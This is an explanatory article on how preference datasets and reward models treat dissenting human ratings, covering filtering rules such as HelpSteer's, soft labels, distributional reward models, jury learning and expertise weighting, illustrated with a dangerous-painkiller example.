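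Tracking the two questions together also affects which check to choose. A platform might give even odds that the label is right and even odds that the bias is active. If it suspects that the label is either right with the bias inactive or wrong with the bias active, another review is useless. If it suspects that the label is either right with the bias active or wrong with the bias inactive, a review is very informative, because reviewers would support the label 95% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. A platform that stored only the two separate probabilities couldn't tell these situations apart.

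In simulations, JABER's expected loss was on average 4.65% lower than that of a version that stored the probabilities separately, with reductions ranging from 0.6% to 13.2% across 25 settings. In another simulation, its expected loss was 10.05% lower than that of a version that planned only one check ahead, or 3.40% lower when errors carried a smaller penalty. Expected loss counts checks as well as mistakes, so these percentages don't measure the reduction in wrong labels.

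These gains are modest, especially as the simulations gave JABER the true accuracy of every check and the true strength of each bias. When the researchers changed the shape of the relationship between those strengths and the reviewers' answers, JABER kept an advantage of between 2.3% and 5.9% over separate probabilities. Real platforms would have to estimate the strengths, and mistakes could raise their costs. In one test on health questions, JABER estimated that fresh labels would be right 72.7% of the time, but they were right 80% of the time. It therefore left every item unresolved, even when fresh labels were cheap and always asking for one would have cost less.

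Yang and colleagues also tested JABER on 40 factual claims, with language models in place of human reviewers and background information that was sometimes deliberately misleading. One claim was that *The Hobbit* did not come out on 21 September 1937, its true publication date. The claim was originally labelled false, which was correct, but the background gave the date as 22 September. A reviewer accepted the claim, and the new label was "true". JABER estimated a 76% chance that this wrong label was right, but still sent the item to an arbitrator, which looked up the date independently and restored the correct label.

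JABER made no errors on the 40 claims, but neither did several simpler methods. One of them, which fixed the order of its checks in advance, took exactly the same steps as JABER. The test shows that the procedure can run with real models, but it is too small and artificial to show how well JABER would handle human raters.

Another dataset shows that useless reviews occur in practice. On a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, language-model judges supported 68.8% of correct initial choices and 68.5% of incorrect ones. Buying more of those judgements added expense but almost no information about whether the first label was right. A developer could run the same check on human reviewers with a few hundred reference answers before paying for thousands of reviews.

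### Separating quality from shared influences

Researchers using JABER must specify in advance which biases to look for. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to identify shared influences from the scores themselves. Their method combines scores from several language models and assumes that each score reflects both the quality of an answer and other influences, such as a preference for long answers.

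The version for numerical scores first analyses how the judges' scores vary together. It separates factors that affect many judges at once from links between particular judges, which might be due to a shared model family. By default, it treats the strongest factor as quality, because Zhao and colleagues expect quality to affect every judge and other influences to be weaker or limited to some judges. It then combines the scores according to how strongly each judge's scores reflect that factor.

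Zhao and colleagues report that CARE reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 public benchmarks. This suggests that when language models are the judges, the strongest shared factor is often close enough to quality to be useful. It doesn't prove that the same is true for people.

Like the Dawid–Skene procedure, CARE would treat length as quality if length explained more of the variation in raters' scores than quality did. It would then give the most weight to the raters whom length sways most and the least to the pharmacy worker. Zhao and colleagues suggest alternatives, including choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly, but that method could also select length if nearly all raters share the preference for it.

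Human data would also be harder to analyse. A language model can score every answer in a dataset, which gives CARE a complete table of scores. Most human raters judge only a small share of the items, so any two raters may have judged few of the same ones.

Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human-rated items when the strongest factor may not be quality. This is reasonable if the judges are language models and the human raters don't share their biases. If the judges are people, the check needs a source other than the impressions of similar people.

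## What reward modelling does with dissent

All of these checks require access to the dissenting votes, but many preference datasets no longer contain them by the time anyone trains a reward model.

### How filtering removes the fifth vote

Nvidia researchers have described how they filtered ratings for two public datasets. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people score the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 4. If the scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored the answer. The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most, then dropped about 10% of the data because even those scores differed by more than two points. Their vendor also removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. In all, the researchers and the vendor discarded about half of the ratings.

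Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied similar rules to direct comparisons. Three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They could also say that neither answer was valid. The researchers then processed the votes in four steps:

1. Drop the pair if any rater says that neither answer is valid.
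2. Keep the three votes that agree most.
3. Drop the pair if those three differ by more than two points.
4. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number. A result of 0 is a tie, which the researchers publish but don't use to train reward models.

In the painkiller case, the outcome depends on how many people vote and how strongly. Negative numbers favour A.

| Votes | Votes kept | Result |
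|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −2, −1, 3 | −2, −2, −2 | "A is better" |
| −3, −2, −2, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −2 | "A is better" |
| −3, −1, 2 | All three | Pair dropped |
| −1, −1, 1 | All three | Tie, not used in training |

When four raters choose A and one chooses B, the closest three votes for A are always at least as close together as any three that include the vote for B. Step 2 can therefore keep the dissenter's vote only if there is a tie for the closest trio.

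No dissent can reach the reward model. Votes for opposite answers differ by at least two points, so three votes that pass step 3 can favour different answers only if all three are "slightly better". Their average then rounds to 0, and the researchers leave the pair out of training. Every pair they train on therefore has three retained votes for the same answer, even if two other raters chose the other.

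Wang and colleagues explain that agreement seemed crucial in their early tests for HelpSteer2, and that noisy scores could confuse a model about what deserves a high score. They recognise that some differences reflect taste, and chose the two-point limit as a compromise between removing noise and keeping data. HelpSteer3-Preference includes step 3 because a wide spread suggests that the task is too subjective or that raters missed something important. That is a good reason to examine the painkiller pair, but when five people vote, step 2 removes the dissent before step 3 can detect it.

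HelpSteer2's extra raters do give a dissenter another chance to find someone who agrees with her. Suppose two raters give A a 4, the pharmacy worker gives it a 0, and two more people then score it. If one person in ten would notice the danger and give A a 0, and everyone else would give it a 4, the chance that both new raters agree with her is 1%.

Reward models trained on these datasets do well in tests. A model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had only one rater per answer. But HelpSteer2 also used different prompts, and its answers came from stronger models, so the gain doesn't show how much filtering helped.

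Some developers have kept more dissent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers chose in 2022 not to filter raters by agreement, although they banned a few who did very poor work. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

### Agreement that the filter guarantees

Filtering also makes it hard to tell from the published votes how much dissent there was. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, used HelpSteer3-Preference to test whether strong preferences predict agreement better than weak ones. They withheld one rater's vote at a time and, when the remaining raters all chose the same answer, checked whether the withheld vote matched.

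| Average strength of the other votes | Withheld votes | Agreed with the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher in the strongest group than in the weakest, with a 95% interval of 2.98 to 4.32. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that stronger preferences are easier to reproduce. They warn that the perfect scores apply only where the other raters already agreed.

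The filter alone could produce the perfect scores. The 2,467 pairs in the test yielded 7,165 withheld votes, exactly the number expected if each pair had three votes, with 2,349 pairs unanimous and 118 split two to one. The published files therefore seem to contain only the votes left after filtering. Those votes can include a dissent only if all three are "slightly better", so agreement must be 100% whenever the other votes average more than 1.

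In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined every individual vote in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, including pairs that HelpSteer2's original release had filtered out. On 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of MultiPref pairs, each answer had at least one rater who considered it significantly better than the other.

### What most dissent is about

Discarding dissent matters less if the dissent is seldom informed. Zhang and colleagues count a pair as diverging if raters disagree about which answer is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

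| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
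| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements among raters. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste. For example, one prompt was about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, so people might prefer different answers without anyone being mistaken.

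The last row allows a rough estimate of how often a dissenter might know about a mistake. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and errors played a part in 14% of those, or about 5.5% of all pairs. The same calculation gives 5.8% for HelpSteer2. Even in those pairs, the dissenter may be the one who missed the error. So if a developer knows only that someone dissented on an ordinary chatbot question, the dissent probably didn't come from knowing about a factual mistake. But 5.5% of MultiPref is still more than 500 pairs, and some factual errors, such as a dangerous dose, matter much more than formatting problems.

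The estimate could also be too low. Zhang and colleagues assigned the causes by analysing the pairs themselves, and anyone doing this for the painkiller case could easily write "length" and overlook the dose. Some disputes about safety or complexity also depend on facts. A set of medical questions would probably contain more informed dissent than a general mix including poems and gift ideas.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the question is asked. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysian participants judged whether each of three answers was acceptable, instead of choosing the best. Three participants judged the answers to each of the 107 prompts. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. The answers in one position won on only 14 prompts but were acceptable to a majority on 73.

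The study was small and used prompts likely to divide people, so the 79% may not apply elsewhere. But having raters judge each response separately could help an informed dissenter. In the painkiller case, all five raters might accept B while only four accept A, so B would have wider support even though four prefer A.

### What a reward model learns from four votes to one

If the dissenting vote survives filtering, the next step is training. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula that Horter and colleagues modified. With β fixed at 1, it is:

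P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's

Suppose a developer trains on the actual split of 80% for A and 20% for B. Writing p for the probability above, the training loss is

−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

The loss has slope p − 0.8 in d, so it is lowest when p = 0.8. That happens at d = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

If the developer records only "A is better", the loss is −ln p, where p is the model's predicted probability that A is better. The slope of the loss with respect to d, the gap between A's score and B's, is p − 1. This is always negative, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, which is 0.22 when d is 1.39, 0.05 when d is 3 and 0.007 when d is 5. Training therefore pushes the gap wider without limit, although in practice developers stop after a while and the scores also have to suit other pairs.

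Neither version records why the fifth rater dissented. A difference of 1.39 fits four raters who are sure of A and a pharmacy worker who is sure of B. It fits just as well if all five raters have no firm view and would each choose A 80% of the time.

Real reward models don't reliably show that raters were divided. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on majority labels and on all individual votes, then tested whether a small difference in scores signalled a disputed pair. They measured the chance that a disputed pair gets a smaller difference than an undisputed one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The figure of 1.39 describes a model that fits one pair exactly, but for a new pair the model has to predict from the text whether people will disagree, which these models couldn't do.

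### When a minority's knowledge becomes part of an average

A reward model usually learns from many people's votes without data on who cast them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but isn't in the model's input, such as a rater's identity, values or mood. They prove that with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect orders them by their average chance of beating the others.

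Suppose 80% of raters rank answer A first, B second and a vague answer C third. The other 20% know that the dose in A is dangerous, so they rank B first, C second and A third.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 20% | – | 100% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 0% | – | 10% |

The informed minority loses, and the reward model gives its highest score to the dangerous answer.

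If the dataset gains three more answers that every rater ranks below B and on the same side of A as C, B moves into first place. A still beats each of the other answers 80% of the time, but B now beats four answers 100% of the time and A 20% of the time, for an average of 84%. The raters' preferences haven't changed, and 80% of them still prefer A to B. Whether the informed raters' preferred answer comes first therefore depends on which other answers happen to be in the dataset.

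Raters who understood the rule could also exploit it. In the version with six answers, the majority could put A back in first place by pretending to rank B last. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts are known to give voters an incentive to misreport their rankings.

Votes also leave out how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from wealthy families and would prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose including the information makes each wealthy student one unit worse off and each low-income student 50 units better off. If 80% are wealthy, the average student gains 9.2 units (0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1), yet 80% vote against including it. The low-income students know their own needs, rather than a fact that everyone else has missed. But votes also leave out the severity of a pharmacy worker's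 warning, because a vote based on "A could cause a serious bleed" counts no more than one based on "A is a little more complete".

The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. To account for the size of a harm, developers have to ask raters how large it is.

### Soft labels

The simplest alternative to a majority label is to train on the 80–20 split, which is called a soft label. Training on the five votes as separate examples has the same effect on average, as *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows for classifiers. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that on genuinely uncertain items, the spread of people's answers is the ground truth. That is reasonable when raters judge how polite a remark is, but four votes in five for A don't make the dose 80% safe.

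A soft label preserves the pharmacy worker's vote, but A still gets the higher score, and later training can greatly increase that advantage. Developers usually penalise the chatbot during this training for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the penalty has weight β and d is A's lead in score, the ideal result multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving A instead of B by e^(d/β). When d is ln 4 and β is 0.1, the multiplier is 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the chatbot would almost never give B, although a fifth of the raters preferred it. The multiplier would match the 4 to 1 split in the votes only if β were 1.

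Soft labels also seem to make less difference than one might expect. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared models trained on soft labels, and models of individual raters, with models trained on majority labels for detecting sexist comments. None of the 16 comparisons showed a clear difference in the standard measure of performance. The models trained on soft labels gave slightly higher disagreement scores to contested comments than to unanimous ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they were only 0.01 to 0.08 better at this than a simple model based on word frequencies.

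There is some evidence that information about disagreement improves reward models on tests that measure more than fit to the same raters. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats agreement among raters as a sign of a stronger preference. Its model scored 3.0 percentage points higher than a Bradley–Terry model on the benchmark described in *RewardBench 2* (2025), with gains in areas including mathematics and safety. It also matched the Bradley–Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. These results suggest that disputed pairs are less reliable training data than undisputed ones. They don't show that the method recovers correct minority judgements, because the model still learns to prefer the majority's choice, only less strongly.

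### Scores with a spread

A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Suppose answer A averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2, because most raters like it and a few consider it dangerous, while answer B averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A developer who compares averages will choose A. A cautious developer might instead compare the scores that each answer exceeds 99% of the time. These are about −2.7 for A and −0.2 for B, so that developer would choose B.

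Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this kind of caution on Anthropic's public preference data. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, and the researchers trained models on both sets without labelling them. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful response, so the researchers knew the right choice.

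| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and variance, used cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probability of each score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Probability of each score, used cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both new models did better than the standard one when the researchers compared cautious scores but worse when they compared average scores, so recording the spread didn't help by itself. The best version made about half as many harmful choices as the standard model but agreed with raters about helpfulness slightly less often.

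Of these results, this one comes closest to showing protection for an informed dissenter, because the test has a right answer and only some of the raters give the warning. But half of the training comparisons favoured harmlessness, whereas very few raters may know about a particular drug combination. The same caution would let a few raters with an outdated handbook steer a chatbot away from a safe treatment.

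Zhang and colleagues trained similar models on HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Their models scored between 0.58 and 0.65 on the measure of disputed pairs, where the Bradley–Terry models scored below 0.5. Those scores are better than chance, but too low to find individual disputes reliably. The models predicted raters' choices about as well as the Bradley–Terry models, but the researchers didn't test whether those choices were correct.

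A comparison can also fail to show which answer is controversial. If scores follow bell curves, a 4–1 split for A shows only that A's average exceeds B's by 0.84 times the standard deviation of the difference. The cautious choice is B if all the spread is in A's score, but A if it is all in B's. Comparisons with other answers can help, but Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that no number of comparisons can determine the scale of the scores, because multiplying every average and standard deviation by the same number leaves the predicted votes unchanged.

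Fang and colleagues' solution is to add two yes-or-no labels for each answer, which indicate whether it passes a low and a high standard of quality. Suppose the standards are scores of 0 and 2, and A has an 80% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second. A's average must then be 2 and its standard deviation about 2.4. They report better results than other methods on four datasets. But they derived the extra labels from automatic scores, including those of other reward models, which might be as biased towards long answers as the raters are. In the painkiller case, asking the five raters whether A is acceptable would be more useful.

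### One model for each rater

If averaging is the problem, developers can avoid it by predicting each person's preferences separately. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes a similar method, which infers a hidden description of each user and trains a reward model that takes it into account.

This preserves the pharmacy worker's view and would work well for differences in taste, but it doesn't help users who lack her knowledge. A chatbot fitted to a user who likes long, confident answers would still recommend the dangerous dose to that user. The developer still has to decide whose reward model to use for a question about drugs.

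Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes that choice explicit. A model learns to predict how each rater would label an item. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, and the system draws matching raters from the dataset and combines their predicted labels. A developer could put pharmacists on the jury for medical questions and comedians on the jury for jokes.

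A few pharmacists on the jury may not be enough. Suppose each predicted pharmacist has an 80% chance of rejecting the dangerous answer, each ordinary rater has a 5% chance, and their predictions are independent. A jury of twelve with seven pharmacists would produce at least seven votes against the answer only about 30% of the time, compared with 98% for a jury of twelve pharmacists. The developer therefore has to know in advance what kind of knowledge the question needs. The jurors are also only predictions, so they can't look up a new drug interaction as a real pharmacist could.

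### Weighting votes by expertise

Developers could also use a single reward model but give better raters more weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability, weights their votes in proportion, and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree. If the estimates come only from agreement among raters, a shared bias can distort them. In the earlier length example, the Dawid–Skene estimates were 58% for the pharmacy worker and 92% for the others, so her share of the vote would fall from 20% to about 14%.

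She might be outvoted even if the estimates of each rater's accuracy are correct. Suppose reference answers show that she is right 95% of the time on questions about drugs and the other four are right 60% of the time. If votes are weighted in proportion to accuracy, her vote for B counts for 0.95 and the other four total 2.4, so A wins. Under Bayes' rule, her vote favours B by 19 to 1, while the other four together favour A by (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about 5 to 1, if they are independent, so B leads by nearly 4 to 1. Proportional weighting gives an expert's vote only somewhat more weight than each of the others, even when it may be strong enough evidence to outweigh all of them combined.

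*REALM* (2026) estimates each rater's expertise while training the language model, without reference answers. It ranked raters of known reliability correctly in all 15 tests. On most datasets, its estimate of the best rater's expertise was between 0.81 and 0.99, fairly close to the true value of 0.9. But on the dataset with only two options per question, the estimate was 0.28. A good rater is hard to distinguish from a lucky one when there are only two options, as there are in a preference pair.

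Other researchers deliberately give minority votes less weight. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image-generation models, uses raters' confidence and agreement to identify minority preferences and reduce what it calls their negative impact. This could make sense if most minority votes are mistakes, but it also treats informed dissent as a mistake.

### Sending disputed pairs to specialists

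None of these methods adds new evidence about the dose, but a specialist could. In the HelpSteer2 example, the two extra raters had a 1% chance of both noticing the danger. If they were pharmacists who would each notice it 80% of the time, the chance would be 64%.

HelpSteer3-Preference recruited specialists as raters. They needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for other languages. Wang and colleagues report that their reward models scored roughly ten percentage points higher than earlier ones on two benchmarks. The dataset was also more than four times as large as its predecessor, so the improvement can't be attributed to the specialists alone. The filter still discards a specialist's rating when she disagrees with her colleagues, as it would any other rater's.

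The choice of raters can change many labels without affecting overall results. *Whose Gold?* examined 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Both groups' labels still produced the same ranking of the six chatbots, because the differences largely cancelled out. A developer who checked only the ranking would miss these differences, which could affect a reward model because it learns from individual pairs. The study doesn't show which group was right.

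Experts already settle disputes in some benchmarks. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three people with PhDs ranked research reports and discussed the rankings they disagreed on, which raised their agreement from 63% to about 85%. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a senior annotator decided cases where two others disagreed. Neither study tested whether settling disputes this way produces a better reward model. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used pairs where the majority is known to be wrong to compare specialist review of disputed training pairs with soft labels or weighted votes.

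Reviewing every dispute would be expensive. In 10,000 pairs like MultiPref's, about 3,900 would go to specialists, and about one in seven of those (550) would involve an error. JABER could help developers decide which reviews are worth the cost, if they had good estimates of the reviewers' accuracy.

Raters' written reasons may offer a cheaper way to choose which disagreements to send to an expert. HelpSteer3-Preference required raters to justify each vote in one or two sentences, so a rater who wrote "This dose is dangerous with a blood thinner" would have made a checkable claim. Developers could search the votes they are about to discard for claims like this and send only those response pairs to a pharmacist.

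The pharmacist's verdict then has to replace the majority's label. If developers add it as a sixth vote, A still wins four to two. A rule that keeps the three votes that agree most will discard the pharmacist's vote along with the dissenter's.
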